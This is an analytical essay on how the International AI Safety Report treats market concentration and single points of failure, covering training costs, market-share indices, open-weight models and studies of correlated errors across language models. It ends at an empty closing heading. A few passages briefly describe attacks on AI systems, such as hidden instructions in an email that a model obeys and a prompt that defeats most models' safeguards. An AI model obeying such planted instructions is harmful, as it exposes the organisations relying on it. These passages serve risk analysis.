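# Market concentration as a systemic risk in the International AI Safety Report

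## The report, its editions and how it expresses uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they carry and how well people can manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work, which began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

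Most of the risks in the International AI Safety Report concern what a model does or what someone does with it, but a few concern the industry that makes the models. The 2024 and 2025 editions warned of market concentration (the degree to which a few companies control an industry) and single points of failure (parts of a larger system whose failure disrupts the whole). They also warned of an AI R&D divide, a gap between regions in AI research and development caused by unequal computing power, talent, money and infrastructure. The 2026 edition dropped the sections on market concentration and the divide, and moved single points of failure to a chapter on risk management. How far readers can rely on these warnings depends on who writes the report, what rules they follow, and how they express uncertainty.

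### Who writes it

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support the review. The British government's AI Security Institute (until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. Governments and international bodies nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The writers, mostly academics and think-tank researchers, had "full discretion" over the content of all three versions. Climate scientists have less freedom at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Neither full edition recommends policies.

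*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the Interim Report, presented the work of 75 experts, done in about six months. It excluded input from companies to avoid conflicts of interest, though Bengio announced in a closing note that the next edition would invite it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the 2025 Report, drew on 96 experts and on evidence published before 5 December 2024. Its industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI joined them for the following edition. On most topics such reviewers bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but the discussion of market concentration is about the companies themselves. They have no vote, since the writers take up comments only "where appropriate", but these later editions no longer exclude industry input as the Interim Report did.

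Two shorter Key Updates appeared between the full editions. The October 2025 update covered advances in reasoning models and the difficulty of monitoring and controlling them, and the November 2025 update dealt with technical safeguards and risk management. Neither focused on market structure. The 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed, which involved over 100 experts and used evidence up to December 2025. The United States, home to most of the companies concerned, nominated a panel member for the first two versions of the report but is not listed among the nominating countries in the third.

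| Edition | Experts | Market concentration and single points of failure | AI R&D divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | 75 | Section 4.3.3 | Section 4.3.2 |
| 2025 Report, January 2025 | 96 | Section 2.3.3 | Section 2.3.2 |
| 2026 Report, February 2026 | Over 100 | A passage of section 3.1, on single points of failure | No section |

### What "systemic risk" means

All three editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2024 and 2025 editions place market concentration and the divide among the systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The 2025 Report has a similar definition, which places such risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models".

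Both full editions note that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently. In the Act, the term applies to particular models that have a high impact on society, judged by criteria such as the amount of computation used to train them and their number of users. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon poses a systemic risk under the Act, but the report classifies that danger as malicious use. The report counts a few companies' hold on cloud computing as a systemic risk, but the Act's term does not cover this because market concentration is not a property of any model.

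The sections themselves also use "systemic" in the sense familiar from banking. The Interim Report states that dependence on a few AI systems "introduces systemic risks", meaning that an error or attack could spread and cause widespread disruption. Single points of failure are also systemic in this sense, but the power that concentration gives to a few companies is not, because it can exist without anything failing.

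### The narrower scope of 2026

The 2026 Report keeps only two systemic risks, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. It discusses single points of failure under one heading in section 3.1, on technical and institutional challenges, where it says that a fault in a widely shared model can spread to every application built on it. Earlier editions treated the cost of training a leading model as a barrier to new firms. In the 2026 Report, the same section gives this cost as a reason why outside scientists cannot replicate the companies' work.

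Bengio writes in the foreword that, after "extensive consultation", the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis is therefore most useful. The narrower scope was also meant to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations body. A footnote describes what the 2025 Report covered and the new edition does not as "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The words "such as" leave room for market concentration and the R&D divide, but the footnote names neither, and the new edition does not explain why they were dropped. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, writes in a separate foreword that the edition reviews wider impacts on labour markets, human autonomy and "concentration of power", but the table of contents has sections on the first two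 and not on concentration of power.

The new scope explains the omission of copyright better than the omission of concentration. One can argue that it justifies both, since concentration is a fact about markets, which economists and competition authorities have long had tools for studying. But Bengio and colleagues defend their focus on the ground that policymakers' difficulties are worst "where scientific understanding is thinnest", and a year earlier the 2025 Report had described research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI as scarce. By that test, concentration had a strong claim to stay. Labour market impacts, which are just as much a broad social effect, did stay. Concentration also arises at the frontier if, as the earlier editions held, the expense of frontier models keeps competitors out.

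Bengio wrote in the closing note of the Interim Report that the next edition should cover the divide in more detail. The next edition did so. The edition after that dropped the section, though it still includes remarks on the uneven adoption of AI across regions.

It is unclear whether the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has addressed market concentration. The panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, with Maria Ressa, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. It groups its findings into seven domains, which include the science of AI, health, education, human rights, child safety and governance. No domain has market concentration in its title, though the subject would fit most naturally under "economic implications". The panel's next annual report is due in time for a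 UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

### A risk or a risk factor

The move to the chapter on risk management can also be read as a sign that concentration never belonged among the risks. Section 4.4.1 of the Interim Report begins by stating that risk factors "are distinct from risks". They are conditions that make risks more likely to occur, or worse when they do. The glossary defines an AI risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and gives weak guardrails as an example of a risk factor, since they cause no harm until someone exploits them.

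Market concentration looks much more like weak guardrails than a harm. It already exists, so asking for its probability makes little sense, and most of the harms the International AI Safety Report describes from it happen through a bug, a cyberattack or a bias that many organisations inherit at once. Single points of failure are the same kind of condition. The report comes close to treating concentration this way in section 4.4.1, where it lists rapid deployment to very large numbers of users as a technical risk factor and refers back to the section on concentration to explain it.

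The reclassification does not fit every part of the subject. If a handful of companies can make decisions that bind everyone else without being accountable to anyone, many people would call that a harm in itself, whether or not any decision turns out badly. The same goes for the higher prices and slower innovation that come with weak competition. The R&D divide is also mixed, because a country's dependence on foreign suppliers is a condition, while the inequality it may deepen is a harm.

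Section 4.4.2 of the Interim Report includes competition among its societal risk factors, arguing that developers who race for market share may have limited incentives to spend time and money on safety. The 2026 Report repeats the point under the heading of market failures. The reports therefore treat too little competition as a risk and too much as a risk factor. Both can be true, since a few large firms may race each other hard, but a policy that addressed one problem could make the other worse.

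An analyst can try to estimate a risk's likelihood and severity, and then rank it against other risks. A risk factor changes the estimates for other risks, so ranking it beside them counts part of the same harm twice. Bengio and colleagues do not say that they moved single points of failure for this reason, though the new position suits a risk factor better than the old one did.

### How the writers signal doubt

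The International AI Safety Report neither attaches probabilities to its claims about the market nor grades them. It expresses uncertainty less formally, most often through its choice of verbs. The executive summary of the 2025 Report states as fact that a small number of companies "currently dominate" the market, and the next sentence says that this concentration "could make societies more vulnerable" to several systemic risks. Statements about the present state of the industry tend to be in the indicative, while statements about harm tend to use "can", "could" or "may". A reader who skims will miss this difference and take both kinds of claim as equally certain.

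The wording also changes between editions. The 2024 report describes a concern about general-purpose AI's "potential" to centralise decision-making in a few companies more than ever before. The 2025 report states that a few companies "will likely dominate" decisions about how to build it and where to use it. This wording is more confident, but the claim is narrower because it covers only decisions about AI. The text does not specify what probability "likely" means.

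The 2025 Report also appeals to consensus, stating that "the previous consensus" that concentration is high "has continued to hold". That consensus is only about how concentrated the market is, but because the section has "single points of failure" in its title, readers can easily take it to cover the consequences of concentration as well. The corresponding section of the Interim Report states that market power is concentrated and does not mention a consensus.

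Each section on a risk in the 2025 Report names an "evidence gap", a question on which research is missing or too weak to guide policy. For concentration, the gap is the lack of established methods for modelling the effects of a single point of failure. For the divide, it is the lack of evidence about which remedies work. Each section also describes challenges for policymakers without proposing solutions. These labelled passages are the most informative hedges in the report because they show which claims are weak. To help readers judge the sources, the report also puts an asterisk next to references published by an AI company and preprints at least half of whose authors work for one.

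The reports give less space to open disagreement. The panel's procedures for the Interim Report allowed members to have their remaining objections printed on a page headed "Differing views". Only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, did so. He found the tone excessively negative and asked for more on societal impacts and human rights assessments. Nobody recorded a dissent about concentration or the divide. The contents pages of the two full editions list no such page, although the 2025 Report acknowledges that its writers disagree on several questions "minor and major".

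The International AI Safety Report describes an underlying "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may be unprepared or too late to act. The 2025 Report gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The UN panel describes the same problem in its own report. The dilemma applies unevenly to market concentration. Governments can track concentration by measuring market shares each year, but a weakness that many hospitals or banks share through the same model may show no sign until it causes a failure.

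### Two more explicit methods

The IPCC has gone furthest in defining such language. It grades its confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of evidence and the degree of agreement among experts. Where it can quantify a result, it adds a likelihood term with a defined range. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Under these definitions, a sentence such as the one about companies that "will likely dominate" decision-making would state a probability of at least 66%, which its writers would have to be ready to defend. The confidence scale would also separate two claims that now appear side by side. The claim that the market is concentrated would probably earn high confidence. The claim that a flaw in one model would bring down several sectors together would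 be hard to grade above low or medium, because by the 2025 Report's own account it rests on proposed scenarios and little research.

The other method is to ask experts for numbers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this with 272 specialists from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi technique, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 participants completed them all. For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to what they expected over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. Participants rated each risk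 twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

Of the 24 risks, power centralisation is the closest to market concentration. The study defines it as the AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups, resulting in an unequal distribution of benefits. Its mean severity was 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest, behind three risks at 3.49. Participants gave it an 18.0% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, with a 95% interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. With precautions, their estimate fell to 11%, and it was one of five risks still above 10%. It was among the top three concerns of 23.5% of the experts, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Competitive dynamics, the race between developers, scored 3.49 on severity, but the experts expected precautions to reduce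 its chance of catastrophe more, from about 17% to 7%.

These figures are explicit but not necessarily accurate. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and the interval reflects variation among the participants' answers. Participants rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so those most worried about a risk may have been the ones who rated it, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030, but with a far higher threshold of 800 million deaths. Power centralisation was also among the risks on which the experts disagreed more, because there is no historical record on which to base an estimate. The category is also wider than market concentration, since it would include a government that used AI to entrench itself,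 yet it might exclude a failure that spread from one shared model through several banks.

The Delphi study is also not an independent check on Bengio's report, because at least six people who helped write the 2026 Report, including two of its chapter leads, are named as authors of the study. Many of the study's authors also served as its experts, so some of the same people contributed to an edition with no section on concentration and to a survey in which the concentration of power ranked near the top.

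## Why the report says a few companies dominate the market

The 2025 Report makes its case in section 2.3.3, which expands on section 4.3.3 of the Interim Report. Developing a leading model costs so much that few firms can try. Those that succeed can spread the cost over all their customers, so a firm with more customers has a lower average cost. Customers also produce data that the firm can use to train better models. For these reasons a few firms lead the market, and the report concludes that they "will likely dominate" decisions about developing and deploying general-purpose AI.

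Training costs are fairly well documented, but the role of user data is not, and neither edition of the report gives market shares for AI models.

### The cost of entry

The Interim Report put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art system at "hundreds of millions, or even billions" of dollars. The 2025 Report omits "or even billions" and adds a chart of estimated training costs from Stanford University's AI Index. The estimates range from $930 for the first Transformer, a research model from 2017, to $191.4 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. They cover only compute (the chips, software and data centres needed to train and run models) and exclude salaries and data.

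From one end of the chart to the other, costs rise nearly eightfold a year. That overstates the trend, because the chart begins with an experiment and ends with a flagship product. Elsewhere, the 2025 Report gives growth of two to three times a year over eight years, and a projection of more than $1 billion by 2027. The chart also includes Meta's Llama 2 70B, which cost an estimated $3.9 million in 2023, about a fiftieth as much as Gemini Ultra. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run its trained parameters. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, describes it as the first open model to approach the frontier. Approaching the frontier was therefore much cheaper than reaching it, although Meta was already a large company.

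A better-known challenge to the cost argument came in January 2025, the month the 2025 Report came out, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason before answering. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so a newcomer would have to spend far more. According to the newsletter Interconnects, DeepSeek came close to the frontier because it switched to reasoning models very quickly and released one sooner than many American companies. A change of method can give an outsider a chance to catch up, though that chance probably won't last long.

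The 2025 Report cites four works as evidence of barriers to entry. Two are broad: a 2021 survey of foundation models by Bommasani and colleagues, and an essay by Brynjolfsson and Ng on how large AI systems can centralise power. The better support comes from a review by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and a paper by the economists Korinek and Vipra. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, Akimitsu calls Korinek and Vipra's paper the most rigorous economics of its kind. Korinek and Vipra found that economies of scale and scope give the market a structural tendency towards concentration. This is good evidence of pressure towards concentration, but other pressures may offset it.

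### Spreading the cost over customers

Training a model costs the same however many customers use it, so a firm with more customers spends less on training per customer. Gemini Ultra cost $191.4 million to train, which is about $191 per customer for a firm with a million customers and $1.91 for one with 100 million. If both firms spend the same amount serving each customer, the smaller one would have to charge each customer about $189 more to recover its costs, which few firms could do.

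The cost advantage of size shrinks as firms grow. Growing from 100 million customers to 200 million saves a firm only another 96 cents per customer. Economies of scale of this kind protect large firms from small ones but do little to help one very large firm beat another, so the market could end up with several very large firms as easily as with one.

The 2025 Report also notes that each query costs little, but people make a great many. The Interim Report cites an estimate that OpenAI spent $700,000 a day on running its systems in April 2023. At that rate, a company would spend as much as Gemini Ultra's training cost in about nine months. Running costs rise with use, so adding customers does not make the running cost per customer negligible. Companies also have to pay to train each new generation of models. If each generation costs two to three times as much as the last, the number of customers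 has to grow just as quickly to keep the training cost per customer from rising.

The section conflates this argument with another, that larger models tend to perform better than smaller ones. Better performance gives a firm a reason to spend more on training, which raises F. But performance that improves with model size is not an economy of scale as economists use the term.

### Data from users

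On data, the 2025 Report claims that people who use a model generate material for retraining it, and that the improved model then attracts more people. Economists call this a data network effect. The report cites two papers for it, by Jin and colleagues (2022) and Gupta and colleagues (2023), both about how to continue training an existing language model on new text without starting again. Jin and colleagues used research papers and tweets, and Gupta and colleagues used standard collections of training text. Their results make it plausible that a developer could keep updating a model with what users write. Neither paper tested whether a developer with more users ends up with a better model, so this part of the report's argument has the weakest support.

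*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) later made this idea more precise with a mathematical model in which the outcome depends on a ratio, η/μ_D. Roughly, η is how much an AI model's use helps improve it, and μ_D is how fast data loses its value. When the ratio is low, several firms can compete. Above a critical value, the industry tends towards a natural monopoly, even if no firm behaves anticompetitively. The paper places early AI models, which were trained on fixed public datasets, below this value, and argues that training on human feedback and synthetic data is pushing the industry above it. However, the critical value follows from the mathematical model's assumptions, and the paper does not measure where the real industry lies.

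Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the effect might arise if companies with closed models use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, directly on user feedback. The newsletter forecasts that this could be the first clear technical area in which those companies dominate open-weight models. However, developers of open-weight models never see the conversations people have when running the models on their own machines, and the best of these models are still only months behind the best closed ones. The gap would probably be wider if user data already decided who led.

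### How concentrated the market is

The 2025 Report defines market concentration to include "reduced competition" and greater control over pricing and innovation, which makes harm part of the definition. Akimitsu's literature review explains that economists have warned against this. A market can become concentrated because efficient firms win customers, and only a close study of that market can establish whether competition has weakened.

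The only market shares in the section come from a chart of cloud computing, the business of renting out remote computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67% of that market. Much of the business is hosting websites and company databases, which has nothing to do with AI. The chart is relevant because AI developers without their own data centres must rent them, but it does not measure companies' shares of the market for AI models.

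The standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of four equal firms scores 2,500. Since 2023 American competition agencies have called a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800; before that the threshold was 2,500. In early 2024 the three cloud companies had about 31%, 25% and 11% of the market, which contributes 961 + 625 + 121 = 1,707 to the index. The smaller providers add a little more, so the cloud market was close to the current threshold and well below the old one. It has since become less concentrated. Akimitsu gives the three companies a combined 63% in 2025 and calculates an index of 1,410.

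Market shares for AI models are harder to find. Akimitsu used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider there had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. The index was 1,149, equivalent to a market of nearly nine equal-sized firms. But developers who use OpenRouter want to switch between models, so they are probably less loyal than most customers, and the data exclude everyone who goes straight to a company's own chatbot. Chinese open-weight models also had about 66% of usage there, which is unlikely to be true of the market as a whole.

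The market looks concentrated if it is defined more narrowly. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, and a market divided among four firms has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,500, whatever their individual shares. The 2025 Report's claim is therefore well supported if the market is closed models at the frontier, but less so if customers regard open-weight models as good substitutes.

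| Market | Date of figures | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | 2025 | 1,410 |
| Closed models, if four firms had equal shares | Illustration | 2,500 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 2025 | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 2025 | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 2025 | About 10,000 |

The lower half of the table shows Akimitsu's main finding, that the suppliers behind the AI developers are far more concentrated than the developers themselves. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Akimitsu argues that public debate about concentration has focused on the wrong part of the industry. The 2025 Report mentions dependence on a few companies for chips, but it discusses the cost of chips more than who makes them.

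### Investments, takeovers and regulators

An index of market shares treats every company as independent, but many in this industry are not. OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups but grew using the money and data centres of much larger companies, so their success is weak evidence against the claim that costs keep new firms out. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records such ties, which a language model extracted from over 13,000 public documents. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and in 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months that the map covers.

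The 2025 Report warns that helping small firms grow can backfire, because dominant firms may buy the promising ones. Three large deals fit this only in part. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for Meta and its rivals Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. ASML became the lead investor in Mistral, a French developer, with about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. SpaceX bought the developer xAI in February 2026, but both were Elon Musk's companies. Partial ownership looks at least as important as outright acquisition, and it is harder to see in market shares.

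Cen and colleagues also use their map to measure concentration, but they count reported relationships instead of sales, so a company that announces many small partnerships looks bigger than one with a few huge contracts. On the 10,000-point scale, their index is 360 for models and 540 for computing hardware. They expect these figures would be higher if weighted by revenue. They also conclude that concentration is rising, partly because the reciprocal of the index has gone up. By their own definition, though, a higher reciprocal means that relationships are spread more evenly. Their other measures do suggest greater inequality, perhaps because many organisations with only one or two ties have joined the network.

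Competition authorities have been cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024), the OECD thought it too early to tell how competition in generative AI would develop, but warned about access to data and computing power. The US Federal Trade Commission has studied how partnerships between cloud companies and model developers affect access to these inputs. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status", which allows stricter regulation, and the decision covers AI features such as AI Overviews. But the decision rests on Google's entrenched position in search, so it supports the worry that a company could carry dominance from an older market into AI, which is different from the 2025 Report's argument about training costs.

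### Open-weight models as competition

If open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, a small group of companies can't raise prices very far. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

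Other estimates of the lag are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, similar to the difference in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Estimates based on public tests may therefore understate the lag. The lag in that analysis was smallest around the release of R1.

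Open models trail the best closed models by a few months, which limits what a leading company can charge for older abilities but not for its newest ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. The top four models on that index were all closed and the next four all open. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its ranking is consistent with Interconnects' description of open models as permanently catching up while the best closed models make new and more valuable tasks possible. Customers can switch to the cheaper model for routine work but still have few suppliers for the hardest work.

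The 2025 Report says in section 2.4 that nobody knows whether open-weight releases will reduce concentration. It says competition is likely to increase among companies that build applications, since they can adapt models they could never have afforded to train. Among the companies that develop the models, concentration could rise or fall. A company whose open model becomes the industry standard can use outsiders' improvements for free and recruit people who already know its technology. According to the report, this was quickly happening with Meta's Llama. Eighteen months later, Chinese open-weight models had about two-thirds of usage in the OpenRouter figures, which suggests that Meta's position was less secure than it looked.

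### Control over decisions and the danger of racing

A few companies can lead the market without controlling what happens to the technology. The 2025 Report's claim covers decisions about both development and deployment, but it is stronger for development, because few organisations can choose what the next frontier model will be able to do. Control over deployment is more dispersed. A company can withdraw a closed model or forbid certain uses of it, but it has no such power over a model that people have already downloaded. Competition also limits a closed developer's power, because its customers can leave.

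That dispersal has a drawback. The Interim Report and the 2026 Report both argue that developers who compete hard may neglect safety. A company that delays a release for more testing bears the disadvantages of the delay, while the public gets much of the benefit. The temptation to cut testing short grows as rivals get closer. With an open-weight model 93 days behind, a three-month delay could use up a company's entire lead.

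One reply is that two companies are enough for a race. Going from ten developers to four might even intensify the race, if each of the four has more to gain from coming first. A monopolist could wait because it would have no rivals, but it would be accountable to nobody. An agreement among rivals to slow down could break competition law.

Another reply is that companies may compete on safety. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, a year of intense competition. They add that most such measures remain voluntary, so a company under pressure could still abandon them.

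Rules that apply to every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful, and the 2025 Report mentions audits and reporting requirements among the possible safeguards. But such rules also have fixed costs. An audit that cost $10 million would add $10 per customer for a firm with a million customers and 10 cents for a firm with 100 million. Regulators could reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them or paying for their audits, but small firms can also release dangerous models.

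## How dependence on a few models could cause widespread failures

Whether something is a single point of failure depends on how much disruption its failure would cause, not on its market share. A company with most of the customers can be easy to replace, while a company with few customers can be essential to them. The 2025 Report gives the example of an AI system so central to the economy or critical infrastructure that a malfunction would cause disruption across society.

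### Four situations under one name

The editions of the report apply the idea to at least four situations, which have different causes and need different remedies. Many organisations may use one model, so a fault in it affects all of them. Many models may run on one company's cloud and stop working when it fails. One attack may work on many systems. Models from separate companies may make the same mistakes.

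| Situation | Example | Would another company's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Many users of one model | An update that makes a popular chatbot worse | Yes, if it is ready to use |
| Many models on one cloud | An outage in one of Amazon's data-centre regions | Only if it runs elsewhere |
| One attack on many systems | A prompt that defeats most models' safeguards | Not if the attack works on it too |
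| The same mistakes in separate models | Rival models choosing the same wrong answer | Often not |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) studies how to insure AI systems that plan and act with little supervision, and it uses stricter terms. It calls a shared model or cloud a single point of failure. It calls a weakness that an attacker could exploit in every system a "correlation" risk, because no single part has to break. It reserves "systemic" for failures that emerge when many AI agents interact, as when trading programs react to one another and crash a market.

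Market concentration alone would not cause any of these failures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of model deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, but most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. Each provider also offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways.

Widespread failures can also happen without a concentrated market. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce, which is not one of the three leading model providers. Outside AI, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines that relied on them cancelled thousands of flights.

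### The scenarios in the three editions

The Interim Report describes an attacker who floods a widely used AI service with requests until it stops responding, which disrupts public infrastructure that depends on it. It also describes several banks that rely on one model, make similar choices and destabilise the market. This could happen even if the model works properly. It could give each bank sound advice to sell a falling asset, but if they all sell at once, the price falls further and they all lose money. A backup model would help against the attack, but not in the bank scenario if it gave the same advice.

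The Interim Report has stronger evidence for bias, a less noticeable kind of shared fault. It cites research that found demographic biases in how the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion depict occupations. Any organisation that uses such a model may reproduce its biases.

The 2025 Report's main scenario is a cybersecurity flaw in a dominant model that exposes banks and government agencies to coordinated attacks. Its section on market concentration does not explain how this would happen. A model does not normally hold a bank's customer records, so the danger comes from applications that let it read or act on them. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email, and a model that processes the email might follow them. The spread of the damage would depend on what each organisation had allowed its model to do. Neither edition of the Report gives a recorded case of its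 scenarios.

The 2026 Report replaces these scenarios with its general claim about faults in shared models. It adds that repairs after deployment are hard because they disrupt operations, and that wider adoption of AI has created more potential points of failure.

Suppose ten banks each depend on a model that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they use ten different models and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If they share one model, it is 1%. The expected number of banks with a failure is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in both cases. Sharing a model reduces the chance that at least one bank has a failure from 9.6% to 1%, but any failure then affects all ten.

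If five of the ten banks switch to a second supplier's model, the chance that all ten fail drops to 0.01%, but the chance that at least five fail rises to 1.99%, about twice what it was with one model.

The 10^-20 figure also depends heavily on the models failing independently. If one in ten of each model's failures comes from a cause that makes all ten models fail at once, the chance that every bank fails is about 0.1%. That is 10^17 times higher, even though no two banks share a supplier.

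### Do separately built models fail alike?

The 2026 Report suggests that apparently independent models may share vulnerabilities because of "model convergence", in which separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. It cites two papers for this, but neither measured shared vulnerabilities.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares the representations of different AI models, which are the lists of numbers a model uses internally to stand for an image or a piece of text. For 78 vision models, the researchers found which images each model placed closest together and measured how much these groups overlapped between models. Models that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language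 models were more similar to vision models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is a strong or a weak resemblance. The researchers suggest that models are converging on an accurate picture of reality. If so, larger models should make fewer false statements, and models would have fewer faults in common.

The other paper, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), surveys earlier studies of vision, language, speech and neuroscience. It describes similarity mostly as an advantage, because similar models are easier to combine.

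Later work has weakened the case for convergence itself. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common measures of similarity give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that items no longer matched between models, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still tended to have the same items as close neighbours, so the result from the 78 vision models, which is based on neighbours, may partly hold.

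Even real similarity between models' internal representations may reveal little about their errors. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the models' representations was 0.875 in the early layers, which showed no sign of whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. Pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar representations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Untrained models with random weights also had more similar representations than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' design. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the biggest commercial systems.

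### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had guessed at random. In a second set of 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. In the second set, after adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. Buying from a different company would therefore avoid few of these shared mistakes.

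Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models can both be right and still count as making the same mistake, which would affect accurate models most. The figures also describe which wrong answer the models choose, not how often they get the same question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring that. All 37 models in the study failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If each model had independently got half the questions wrong, the expected number that all 37 failed would have been practically zero.

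*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a group of models could correct one another. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often won the vote. An organisation that checks one model's answer against several others may therefore get the same wrong answer from them.

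In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which the 2026 Report cites without describing its argument, Kleinberg and Raghavan model firms that hire from the same group of applicants. An algorithm may rank applicants more accurately than any one firm's recruiters do, so each firm has a reason to adopt it. But once they all use it, a firm that chooses after another has to pick from the same ranking, with the same errors, and loses the benefit of an independent judgement. The firms can end up with worse hires overall than if they had all kept the less accurate method.

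Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good recruiters would also have rejected them, so not all of the difference is harm. Peng and Garg, whose work the study discusses, argue that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and those who receive offers have more to choose from.

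### What has gone wrong so far

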